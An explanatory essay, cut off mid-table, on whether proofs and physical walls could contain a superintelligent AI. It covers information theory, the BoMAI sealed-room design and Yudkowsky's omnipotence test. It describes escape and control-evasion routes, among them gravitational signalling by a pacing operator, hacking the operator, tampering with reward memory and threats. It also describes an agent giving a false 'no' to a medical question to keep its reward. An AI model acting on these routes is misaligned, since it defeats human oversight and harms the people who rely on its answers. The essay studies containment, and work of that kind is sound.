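# Is a superintelligent AI limited only by logic, and could proofs about what it cannot know make it safe?

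## What the claim says, and what a proof of ignorance would have to show

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than the ablest human beings. Writers on AI safety ask whether people could keep control of such a system if its aims differed from theirs. One old proposal is to box it, which means restricting its contact with the outside world to a few chosen channels, perhaps a single screen that displays answers. Whether a box would hold depends on what the system could do from inside it. Some writers trust only one limit on a very capable agent, which is that it cannot do anything that involves a logical contradiction. They argue that what we call physically impossible rests on theories that the agent may understand better than we do. Others reply that logical limits are enough, because if someone can prove that an AI has received no information about some matter,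 no amount of intelligence will supply it.

Both camps depart from the more familiar view that physics sets the limit. The explainer *What could a superintelligent AI do* calls the laws of physics "the only hard limit". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, likewise define a superintelligence as a system that may have any amount of computing power and memory but must obey the physical laws of our universe. This limit is hard to fault, since the true laws of nature bind machines too. But the designers of a box have only current theories, which could be wrong. As the explainer points out, Newtonian gravity also had ample evidence behind it until observers found conditions in which it failed. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* is more reassuring and holds that better physics "very likely" won't overturn the laws already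 known, though that is well short of certainty.

### Two readings of "bounded only by logic"

Taken as a statement about power, "limited only by logic" means that a superintelligence could bring about anything that doesn't involve a contradiction. That is close to the classical definition of omnipotence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* begins with the most extreme version, the power to bring about any state of affairs, including impossible ones. Descartes seems to have held this view, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as almost alone in Western theology in doing so. Aquinas and Maimonides thought it incoherent. If an agent could bring about a shapeless cube, a shapeless cube would be possible, and it is not.

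Even God could not bring about every logically consistent state of affairs. It is possible that a raindrop fell, but no agent can now cause it to have fallen, because causes do not come after their effects. Once Parmenides has given a lecture, nobody can arrange for him to lecture for the first time. Many philosophers therefore define omnipotence comparatively, so that a being is omnipotent if no being could exceed its overall power. Someone who says that an AI could do anything consistent is attributing more power to it than these philosophers attribute to a deity.

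The comparison exposes a second weakness. The Stanford entry exempts an omnipotent being from the laws of nature because it could create worlds with different laws, but a computer is made of matter in this one. The entry also defines power as ability plus opportunity, so a being that circumstances kept from using its abilities would not be omnipotent. A box is meant to take away an AI's opportunity. It may fail, but high intelligence does not by itself entail that it will.

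The defensible reading of the phrase is that a superintelligence has many limits, most of them physical, but the logical ones are the only ones we can be sure of without trusting our own science. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a reason for caution without assuming miracles. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. For example, a novice playing a strong chess program cannot foresee its moves, though he can be quite sure that each will be legal. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to constrain AI with machine-checked proofs. Their proposal, in *Provably safe systems*, relies on the same kind of certainty, since no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

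Read this way, the claim is hard to deny, but it is weaker than it sounds. Theorems are about numbers, programs and probability distributions, while an AI is a physical machine. Applying a theorem to an AI requires assuming that the machine fits the theorem's description, and that assumption can be false. For example, a sound proof system contains no proof of a false theorem, but a computer with a faulty memory chip can still display the words "theorem proved". In practice, a proof offers a conditional guarantee that a system is safe if stated assumptions about the world, the hardware or mathematics hold. Logic shows that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but the assumptions themselves need some other kind of evidence.

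### Kinds of limit, from firm to soft

Limits differ in what would have to happen for them to give way.

| Kind of limit | Example | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | No agent can make a shapeless cube | Nothing, unless logic itself goes |
| Mathematical | No agent can write down the largest prime number | A mistake in the proof that there is none |
| Informational | Nobody can tell the sex of a third sibling from a sentence about the first two | Another source of information |
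| Computational | Nobody can test every route through two hundred cities | A method that avoids testing every route |
| Physical | No signal travels faster than light | New physics |
| Practical | Nobody today can build a starship | Time, money and engineering |

The informational and computational rows are easy to confuse, but the difference matters. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives an example of each. In the first, a man says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind, however intelligent, could work out the sex of the third from that sentence, even with infinite time, because the sentence doesn't contain the information. The second is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed, but finding the route takes so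 much computation that, for a couple of hundred cities, the essay estimates it would outlast the universe.

That estimate applies to trying every route. Cleverer methods have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities. Other apparent computational limits may also depend on the method used, and *What are the limits of superintelligence* concedes that few are known for certain. Most of modern cryptography rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that some mathematical problem takes too long for any computer to solve, and a superintelligence is the sort of agent that might find a faster method.

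An informational limit has no such shortcut, but it holds only if the missing information isn't available from another source. The man with three siblings might also share his Facebook page, where a few family photographs would answer the question. The theorem that nobody can extract information from where there is none is as firm as any in mathematics. But the claim that no other source exists is about the world, usually a physical claim, and needs its own evidence.

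### Why "cannot know" and "cannot do" need different proofs

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes boxing as physical or informational containment that limits an AI's sensors and actuators. Sensors correspond to inward channels, meaning any route by which facts about the outside world reach the AI, such as a camera, a keyboard or its training text. Actuators correspond to outward channels, meaning any route by which the AI's computation affects the outside world, including through people who read its output. Both definitions include routes the designers never intended.

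Restricting what an AI can know does not by itself restrict what it can do, or vice versa. A random-number generator wired to the sluice of a dam has no information about the valley below but can still flood it. A prisoner who gets a daily newspaper but may not write or speak to anyone knows a great deal about the world but changes almost nothing in it. A proof that an AI cannot know something therefore has to examine its inputs, while a proof that it cannot do something has to examine its outputs and what happens to them in the world. Ignorance does make some harms less likely, since it is hard to manipulate a reader one knows nothing about, but it does not rule out an accident or a trick that would work on nearly any reader.

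Completely closing the outward channel would also make the AI useless, since nothing it computed could affect anything outside, so nobody wants to do that. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says the field's central problem is to describe a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information relevant enough to affect larger events. Completely closing the inward channel is at least a goal someone could want, and a branch of mathematics defines what it would mean.

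### Measuring ignorance

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads is already mostly right. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces, on average, uncertainty about another:

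I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose a person outside the box tosses a fair coin, and a faulty lamp inside the box shows the result correctly nine times in ten. The AI starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin and ends with 0.47, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits. A lamp that is right half the time carries none. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two quantities are statistically independent, a basic property listed in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

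Now let the AI think about what it has seen. Call the coin X, the lamp Y and the AI's conclusion Z. If the coin can influence the conclusion only through the lamp, the three form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z: given the state of the lamp, the conclusion has no further connection with the coin. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In *Lecture 4* of a university course on information theory, Xie proves this by counting in two ways the information that Y (the lamp) and Z (the conclusion) together carry about X. Counted from the lamp, the total is I(X;Y) plus I(X;Z|Y), which is what the conclusion adds for someone who already knows the lamp. Under the Markov condition the conclusion adds nothing, so the total is I(X;Y). Counted from the conclusion, the same total is I(X;Z) plus whatever the lamp adds, which is never negative. So I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

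The argument holds however intelligent the system that produces Z is. Z may come from a pocket calculator or from a superintelligence that has thought for a million years. With the faulty lamp, neither can do better than repeat what the lamp shows, which is right nine times in ten. Xie's own example is estimating the bias of a bent coin from a series of tosses. The average of the tosses cannot carry more information about the bias than the tosses do.

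Fano's inequality, from the same lecture, uses the number of missing bits to set a minimum probability of error. Suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely codes, or 10 bits of uncertainty. An AI that has received I bits about the code and gets one guess will be wrong with a probability of at least (10 − I − 1)/10. That is at least 0.9 with no information (the exact figure is 1,023 in 1,024, so the bound is loose) and at least 0.6 with 3 bits. This bound applies only to a single guess. If the safe allows another try after a miss, each refusal rules out a code, so the safe itself becomes an inward channel.

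### What a proof of ignorance has to cover

The model for such proofs comes from cryptography. Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined perfect secrecy as the condition that intercepting a coded message does not change the probability an enemy assigns to any possible meaning, even if he has unlimited time and manpower. This is achievable, for example, when the message is a single yes or no. The sender tosses a fair coin and reverses the message if the coin lands heads. An enemy who thought "yes" was 80 percent likely before intercepting the signal still thinks so afterward, because a yes and a no were equally likely to produce the signal he saw. The receiver knows how the coin landed, so he can read the message.

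A cipher can have a huge number of possible keys and still fall far short of this standard. Simple substitution, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, a number with 27 digits. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to single out one solution. With 15 letters, many solutions usually remain possible. With 50, there is usually only one, and only the work needed to find it protects the message.

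Under perfect secrecy, an enemy who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing new about its contents, but he keeps everything he already knew, such as the relative frequencies of English words. Similarly, an AI proven to have received no information still has a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. That prior can be right by luck or, more worryingly, by design. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that any leanings engineers build into a learning system are knowledge that came from somewhere, which makes the AI's own code one of the inward channels. Outsiders also can't be sure what the prior is. Lecture notes from Boston University deal with the corresponding problem for ciphers by requiring secrecy under every possible distribution of messages. For a boxed AI, the same requirement would be that its entire input, including its code, have the same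 probability whatever the fact in question had turned out to be.

The word "entire" is essential, because channels that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Xie mentions two independent fair coins and their total number of heads. The second coin alone carries no information about the first, and the total alone carries half a bit, but together they determine the first coin. In Shannon's cipher, the enemy learns nothing about the message from the signal alone or the key alone, but can read it with both. An inspector who finds each channel into the box harmless on its own has therefore not shown that the AI is ignorant.

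Showing that a channel carries very little information is also weaker than showing that it carries none. Mutual information is an average, so a low value can be consistent with a rare, disastrous leak. For example, a channel that shows a 20-bit password once in a thousand runs, and stays blank otherwise, carries 0.02 bits per run.

A proof of ignorance can cover only facts that could have been otherwise, which excludes mathematics. The trillionth digit of pi has no entropy for a reasoner with unlimited time, because such a reasoner can compute it without outside data. A boxed AI may not have worked it out yet, but it could with more thinking. It could not work out by thinking alone whether there are people outside the box or what language they speak, because those facts could have been otherwise and it lacks the data. Even if its ignorance of such facts were proven, the AI could still discover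 any theorem, including those of game theory and computer science. It could also work out the consequences of any physical laws it supposes, but not which of those laws hold.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help in assessing any argument or design that appeals to proof. What exactly does the theorem state? What kind of object is it about, such as an abstract program, a cipher, or a particular physical chip? What assumptions does it need? What can the system still be used for when those assumptions hold?

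Shannon's cipher does well on all four. Under the theorem, intercepting the encrypted message leaves the enemy's probabilities unchanged. The theorem covers a mathematical scheme, not the messenger who carries the key. It assumes that the key is random, that there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages, and that nobody intercepts the key on its way. The receiver can still read the whole message. But the cipher keeps an enemy ignorant, and nobody wants any work from the enemy, whereas a boxed AI is supposed to be useful while being kept ignorant.

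## The sealed room: can physics be relied on to hold an AI?

A boxed AI must eventually let something out to be useful, and one design tries to control when. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a theoretical agent that shares a sealed room with a human operator. It is a reinforcement learner, so it learns from experience which actions bring a high reward. Such an agent is meant to earn reward only by doing its task well, but a very capable one might earn more by taking control of whatever issues the reward and disabling anyone who could take that control back. The room is designed to remove this incentive.

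### How the room removes the incentive

BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed number of these exchanges makes up an episode, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize the reward of the current episode, which is why its designers call it myopic. The operator may press a button to open the door at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange.

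Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to found a company that would seize the computer and set every reward to 1. The operator cannot found the company until he leaves the room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are final, so the plan earns BoMAI nothing. The same is true of any other plan that works through the outside world.

BoMAI can still influence the world from inside the room, because the operator remembers what he has read when he leaves. The walls only have to delay that influence until it can no longer affect the reward. A small leak would not be enough to change this, because a signal would have to get out and its effect would have to come back in before the episode ended.

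### The theorem and its assumption about memory

BoMAI has to learn that outside plans are useless, and it could learn the wrong lesson. It has a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward he will give after each possible action. Each exchange raises the probability of the models that predicted it well. At the start of an episode BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI asks for this more often when it expects to learn more from it.

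Two models can fit all the evidence equally well and still lead to different behaviour. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other it is the number in a particular memory cell of the computer. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, the two numbers are equal, so the data can't show which model is right. But an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to trick the operator into tampering with the cell after he leaves the room.

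Cohen and colleagues separate the two models by how much memory they need. They represent each model as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can compute only on a short tape of fixed length. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape but cannot make predictions. If a model assumes that the outside world stands still until the door opens, it can compute all outside events on the unlimited tape. A model in which this episode's reward depends on what the operator does outside has to compute those events during the episode, so it presumably needs a longer fixed-length tape.

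The design then penalizes models for the memory they use. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), which gives a later version of the proof, multiplies a model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell of memory it needs during an episode. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells make the prior about a thousand times smaller. If β is 1/100, they make it 10²⁰ times smaller.

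A world-model is benign, in the paper's sense, if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions set off in the same episode. The safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, BoMAI plans with a benign model) = 1.

The proof starts from Hutter's earlier result that, if the true model is in the collection, the most probable model eventually predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour almost perfectly. A severe enough penalty makes it very likely that this model also eventually needs no more memory than the true one. The proof then relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. A sufficiently accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one must therefore be benign.

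Nobody has proved the Space Requirements Assumption. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection for testing learning programs. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and used the width of its largest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory. A task with 2 state variables had a network of width 20, while two tasks with 24 variables had widths of 400 and 1,600. The trend is uneven, since a task with 3 variables had a width of only 8. Several widths are powers of two, such as 64 and 128, which the programmers may have chosen out of habit.

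Even a clean trend would support only the general idea that larger environments take more memory to model. The assumption compares a room on its own with the same room plus the world around it, and the authors found no data on that kind of comparison. They present the exercise as a sign that the assumption can be tested, which is fair, but it gives little reason to believe the assumption is true.

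### What "in the limit" leaves unproved

The theorem guarantees good behaviour only from some unspecified episode onward, and it does not cover earlier episodes. A designer also cannot use it to work out which β is small enough, because it shows only that the probability approaches 1 as β shrinks. Shrinking β penalises memory use more heavily. The true model uses memory too, so its prior probability falls, which weakens the paper's bound on how often BoMAI will need its mentor.

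They have only an informal argument for the early period. BoMAI would quickly learn that reward stops when the door opens, and the mentor could reinforce this through repetition. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn this well before it can model that world in enough detail to make dangerous plans. This is plausible, but they themselves call the argument hand-waving.

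The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pressed this point in the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented an earlier version of the proof. He argued that BoMAI can act on a plan to corrupt its memory only when the model behind the plan makes a different prediction from the correct model. Each such test counts against the wrong model, so BoMAI can act on such plans only finitely often. A theorem about eventual behaviour would then hold even without the special treatment of memory. Christiano concluded that safety in the limit is easier to prove than it sounds, provided that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof in which the agent becomes safe without first trying dangerous behaviour.

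Christiano's proviso is important because a theorem about the limit allows "finitely many" failures, even if one of them is a successful takeover. The later theorem rests on different assumptions but has the same form.

### What BoMAI would be good for

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as its human mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. However, the reward records what the operator thinks of an answer before he leaves the room. Wei Dai, another participant in the forum discussion, gave an example in which this goes wrong. An operator describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI answers no, because saying yes would make him leave and BoMAI would get no reward for the rest of the episode.

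Dai also objected to the word "benign", because an agent that is benign in the technical sense would still hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks an operator can judge without leaving the room. The published papers claim that BoMAI is "unambitious", meaning that it has no incentive to shape the outside world.

An unambitious agent could still threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. This deals with threats he recognizes, but it doesn't help if BoMAI gives a plausible answer that does harm when he follows it, and BoMAI has no incentive to avoid giving one.

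Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. It is meant as a theoretical model for practical designs to follow.

### Building the walls

All of this requires walls that work. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot reach the machine. He types by blocking laser beams with his hand. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, killing the operator.

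The authors make three physical assumptions. Information can travel through space only by waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes. He also cannot control his emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass. They argue from these assumptions that a suitable room could keep the operator's messages to the outside below any chosen number of bits per episode.

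| Possible carrier | Barrier | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and vibration | Near-vacuum, a damped support and random noise | The support is an unsolved engineering problem |
| Pieces of matter | Pressure sensors and explosives | The sensors have to work |
| Light and radio | Faraday cage | It has to cover every relevant frequency |
| Muons from the sky | A lead covering | Without the lead, someone outside could use a muon detector |
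| Neutrinos | None | A person blocks about one every few years |
| Gravitational waves | None | The authors consider them far too weak to detect |

The table has a gap that an AI could exploit without new physics. By Newton's law of gravity, a 70-kilogram operator who steps back from three metres to four metres from an instrument outside the room reduces his pull on it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The most sensitive gravimeters can register a change that small. An operator under the AI's influence could therefore send a slow message by pacing, if an accomplice outside had one. If the designers anticipated this, they could probably drown out the signal by moving heavy weights at random outside the walls.

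### The dispute about unknown physics

Cohen described an early version of this room in the forum discussion, after a commenter said they would not trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligence. The commenter thought the design was thorough engineering but still would not rely on it, because too much could go wrong that nobody had thought of. They added that an AI trying to get out might be able to use the computer, its power supply, the cooling and the air supply.

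Cohen replied that the machinery would be behind a vacuum and that a cap on its power would limit any signal it could make. He argued that if people discovered a new way for information to travel, they would shut BoMAI down or change the room, and that if BoMAI discovered one first, nobody outside would know how to detect the signal. The commenter answered that nobody would need to detect it, since an unknown channel might move matter directly. Cohen conceded that his point had been hasty, though he still thought such channels unlikely.

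Cohen said he was comfortable relying on a proof that something is physically impossible. The commenter replied that a proof can only show that something is impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI may well have a better model. The commenter gave the example of the Alcubierre drive, a speculative method of travelling faster than light. Cohen agreed that his proof would need a model, but said one can assign a probability to that model being right. He thought it extremely likely that, under the true laws of physics, a person or an isolated computer with a modest energy budget can transmit information only in the ways on his list. A proof that assumed this would still be useful.

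The case against relying on physics can be set out in steps:

1. A superintelligent AI may understand physics better than we do.
2. We judge what is physically impossible by theories that may be wrong.
3. So the AI may be able to do things that we consider physically impossible.
4. No discovery can make a logical contradiction possible.
5. We should rely only on limits that no discovery could remove.
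6. Therefore we should rely only on logical limits.

The first premise is plausible, but the AI would need data to understand physics better than we do. BoMAI would have whatever the operator typed, which might include textbooks and experimental results, and it might notice something in them that physicists had missed. But it would have to test any new theory by experimenting with what the room contains.

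The second premise is true, but the third follows from it only if several other conditions hold. Our theories would have to fail in an ordinary room, at ordinary temperatures and energies, and the failure would have to open a channel that a person or a computer could use. Each condition makes an escape less probable. The chance that the AI would overlook such a channel should not lower the estimate much further, since a superintelligence would be good at looking. Cohen estimates the probability that there is no other channel at all, which does not depend on how well the AI searches.

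The fourth premise is also true, but less useful than it seems. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with their computer, an assumption they say all results in computer science make. An AI that had discovered how to signal through concrete might also alter its own memory cells. Any logical limit on a real machine therefore depends on some physics.

The fifth premise is therefore too strict, because it would rule out every safeguard on every machine, including safeguards that rest on theorems. It is more reasonable to weigh how likely a safeguard is to fail against how bad the failure would be. The commenter's worry still matters by that standard. If the failure could be human extinction, even a one percent chance that the list of channels is incomplete would be far too high, and "extremely likely" is too vague to show whether Cohen puts the chance lower than that.

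### How much would a revision have to change?

New theories in physics have mostly kept the old predictions wherever those had been well tested. For a hand moving at one metre per second, Einstein's relativity changes Newton's figure for its kinetic energy by less than one part in 10¹⁷. An engineer in 1800 who calculated how hard a prisoner could shake a wall would not have to correct the answer today.

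New phenomena are a bigger problem than corrected formulas. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts darkened photographic plates through black paper. Someone who had built a light-tight room a few years earlier would not have shielded it against radioactivity, even if he had carefully listed everything then known to pass through walls. People's beliefs about visible light and black paper were correct, but the list was incomplete. Cohen's first physical assumption is also a list, so a discovery could show it to be false without contradicting any past experiment.

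The AI could use the missing carrier only if the operator's muscles or the computer's circuits could produce or disturb it, and if it affected something beyond the concrete. If a carrier took much energy from ordinary matter, physicists would probably have noticed the loss. One that barely interacts with matter could have escaped notice, but it would be hard to send a message with. Physicists did not detect neutrinos until 1956, for example, although tens of billions from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of our bodies each second. Someone designing the room in 1900 would not have known about neutrinos, but the room would have been no less secure as a result.

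The reassurance is weaker for the computer than for the operator, because people have moved their arms around in rooms for a very long time, while an AI could drive its circuits in patterns nobody has tried. A cap on power limits how strong an unknown effect could be but does not rule one out. The risk seems small, but nobody has a sound way to estimate it.

### A physical limit that depends on the method

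Some arguments from physics fail even when the physics is right. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a computer counts through 2²⁵⁶ states, which is the number of possible values of a 256-bit encryption key, and erases one bit at each step. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. The whole count has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ steps, so it takes

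1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ J.

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use nearly 3 × 10²⁰ years of its output. That looks like a limit no intelligence could get around.

But Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase anything to count. Adding one to a counter loses no information, since subtracting one restores the previous value. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation in reversible steps, for which Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy. Nobody has built a large computer that works this way, but the known laws of physics do not forbid it.

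Time is still an obstacle, because the count would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. That figure, too, assumes the computer must visit every state. To find one particular state, a quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps.

The energy argument therefore fails even under the known laws of physics, because it assumes that a superintelligence would compute the way ordinary machines do. The gap in the sealed room is similar. Newton's law was never in doubt, but the room's designers hadn't considered that use of it. When someone claims that physics will stop an AI, their description of what the AI would have to do is usually more doubtful than the law.

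### The omnipotence test

The commenter in the forum discussion concluded more generally that an AI is not safe unless it would be safe with any amount of power. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, had proposed a similar standard. He says designers should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can immediately bring about any possible outcome it chooses. An acceptable design would remain aligned even then, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. He asks why anyone would write a program that fails this test, since it in some sense wants to hurt them and lacks only the knowledge and ability to do so.

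The test is a thought experiment, so it does not matter that no real machine could be omnipotent. Designers who use it do not have to predict what a superintelligence could do, which is the kind of prediction that went wrong in the Landauer example. But nobody can run the test, so designers would have to work out from the program what it would choose if it had unlimited options. This is hard when the program has learned its behaviour from data.

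BoMAI passes at most half of the test. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an omniscient BoMAI would keep doing its task, because knowing how to take over the world would not help it earn reward within the episode. But its good behaviour depends on the room's walls, because an omnipotent BoMAI could immediately set its own reward to the maximum and would have a reason to stop anyone from opening the door.

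The same is true of any AI that is safe only because it is in a box. In the forum discussion, the commenter described a dilemma: the box need not be secure if the AI does not want to get out, while an AI that cannot get out need not itself be safe but won't be very useful. The commenter placed BoMAI among the AIs that do not want to get out, but only for as long as it finds the operator easier to hack than the walls, which offers little reassurance.

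The dilemma assumes that people know which kind of AI they have, and usually they would not. Designers might try to build an AI that passes the test and then box it anyway, in case they had made a mistake. The box would then only have to make a disaster less likely if the design had failed, not withstand every possible discovery in physics. The test does still rule out relying on a box to contain an AI that people expect to be hostile.

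The test also applies to limits on knowledge. The version on Arbital concerns agents "meant to act in the rich real world", so it may not cover a program that only checks proofs. For the agents it does cover, the test assumes that the AI knows every fact. An AI fails if it would be dangerous if it knew more, even if someone has proved that it knows nothing about us. Anyone who fully accepts the test therefore cannot rely on proofs of ignorance alone, just as they cannot rely on concrete walls.

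## The falling apple and the pinball table: how much can be worked out from little data

The data-processing inequality implies that an AI cannot get more information about the world by thinking than its inputs contain. It does not determine how much information a small input contains. A few frames of video might be enough to work out the laws of physics, or they might contain almost nothing useful, and anyone who gives a boxed AI a little data needs to know which is true.

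### A message in the stars

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes brighter or dimmer by the same factor. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 of them, or half a megabyte if each counts as a bit.

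The second group of 32 bits in the sequence differs from the first in only 7 places, and the whole pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so people lay it out as a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. They first take it for a colour picture, but the cells vary more in one direction than in the other, which they would not expect of a flat picture. After years of work, two theories survive, one of which treats the grid as a view of objects in five-dimensional space. Students who have never seen the data test the theories by studying the first 32 rows and predicting the other 224.

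A second grid arrives ten years later and fits small movements of the supposed objects. The third forces a major correction to the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. Much later, the senders try to teach Earth their word for "rock". By then, people on Earth have concluded that their universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer, and they plan an escape. The time from the first lesson to the escape is three days for the senders and half a billion years for Earth.

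Earth stands for a boxed AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if that showed a bent blade of grass. He allows that Newton's theory might still rank higher, so he isn't claiming that the AI would have established relativity.

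The story cannot show that such an inference would succeed, because its author decides which theory turns out to be right. Earth also gets far more than a few frames. Before anyone escapes, the senders have taught Earth a language, explained how to reply and given it access to their internet, where people on Earth read the senders' physics papers and find somebody to mix the contents of some vials. The early grids reveal some physics but no way out. A commenter on the story also objected that the people who decode the grids grew up in a rich world that trained their minds. An AI that had seen nothing but the frames would need some other source of ideas.

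### What n bits can separate

Yudkowsky agrees that finite data limits what anyone can deduce. He says one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he complains that people hear "bounded" and assume the amount is modest, although the power of a supernova is bounded too.

A counting argument gives a similar limit. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. A reasoner that knows only the string must draw the same conclusion from the same string, so it can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. If there are N equally likely hypotheses, its chance of naming the right one is therefore at most 2ⁿ/N. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis in a million, but with a billion hypotheses the chance is at best about one in a thousand.

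Hypotheses are rarely equally likely, and Bayes's rule covers the general case:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | hypothesis) / P(data | rivals).

A hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion, reaches even odds only if the data are about 2⁵⁰ times more probable if it is true than if its rivals are. If each doubling counts as one bit of evidence, the hypothesis needs about 50 bits. A single bit of data can sometimes supply several bits of evidence, when the result is very likely under the hypothesis and unlikely under its rivals. But nobody can count on this in advance, because the average gain in information is never more than one bit per bit of data.

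Fifty bits is very little data. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, and three frames contain about 22 million, so the number of bits alone does not refute the claim about the apple. But a bit is evidence for relativity only if relativity predicts it better than rival theories do, and most pixels in a picture of an apple would look the same under any theory of gravity.

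### What the apple shows

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the AI's list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give relativity a fairly high probability. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. Titotal mentions a weaker reading, in which the AI merely invents the equations, but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could do that too. Titotal cares about whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything.

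Even according to the post, an AI could learn quite a lot from two or three frames of a falling apple. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, and patches disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. An AI could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that its speed is changing. Further frames soon add much less, and frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the first 2,000.

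Knowing that apples fall with constant acceleration is much less than knowing Newton's law, under which all masses attract each other. The attraction between two apples falling side by side is too small for any webcam to show. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Each apple accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared (the post's figure is about ten times too small), which moves it roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. As titotal points out, Henry Cavendish's laboratory measurement of the force between masses required a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

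Newton's law is only one of the explanations that fit the frames. To explain the fall with it, the AI would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view.

| Explanation of the fall | What the webcam would show | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A huge mass below attracts the apple | Constant acceleration | Whether the pull weakens with height |
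| The camera is in an accelerating spaceship | Constant acceleration | Whether apples far apart fall in exactly parallel lines |
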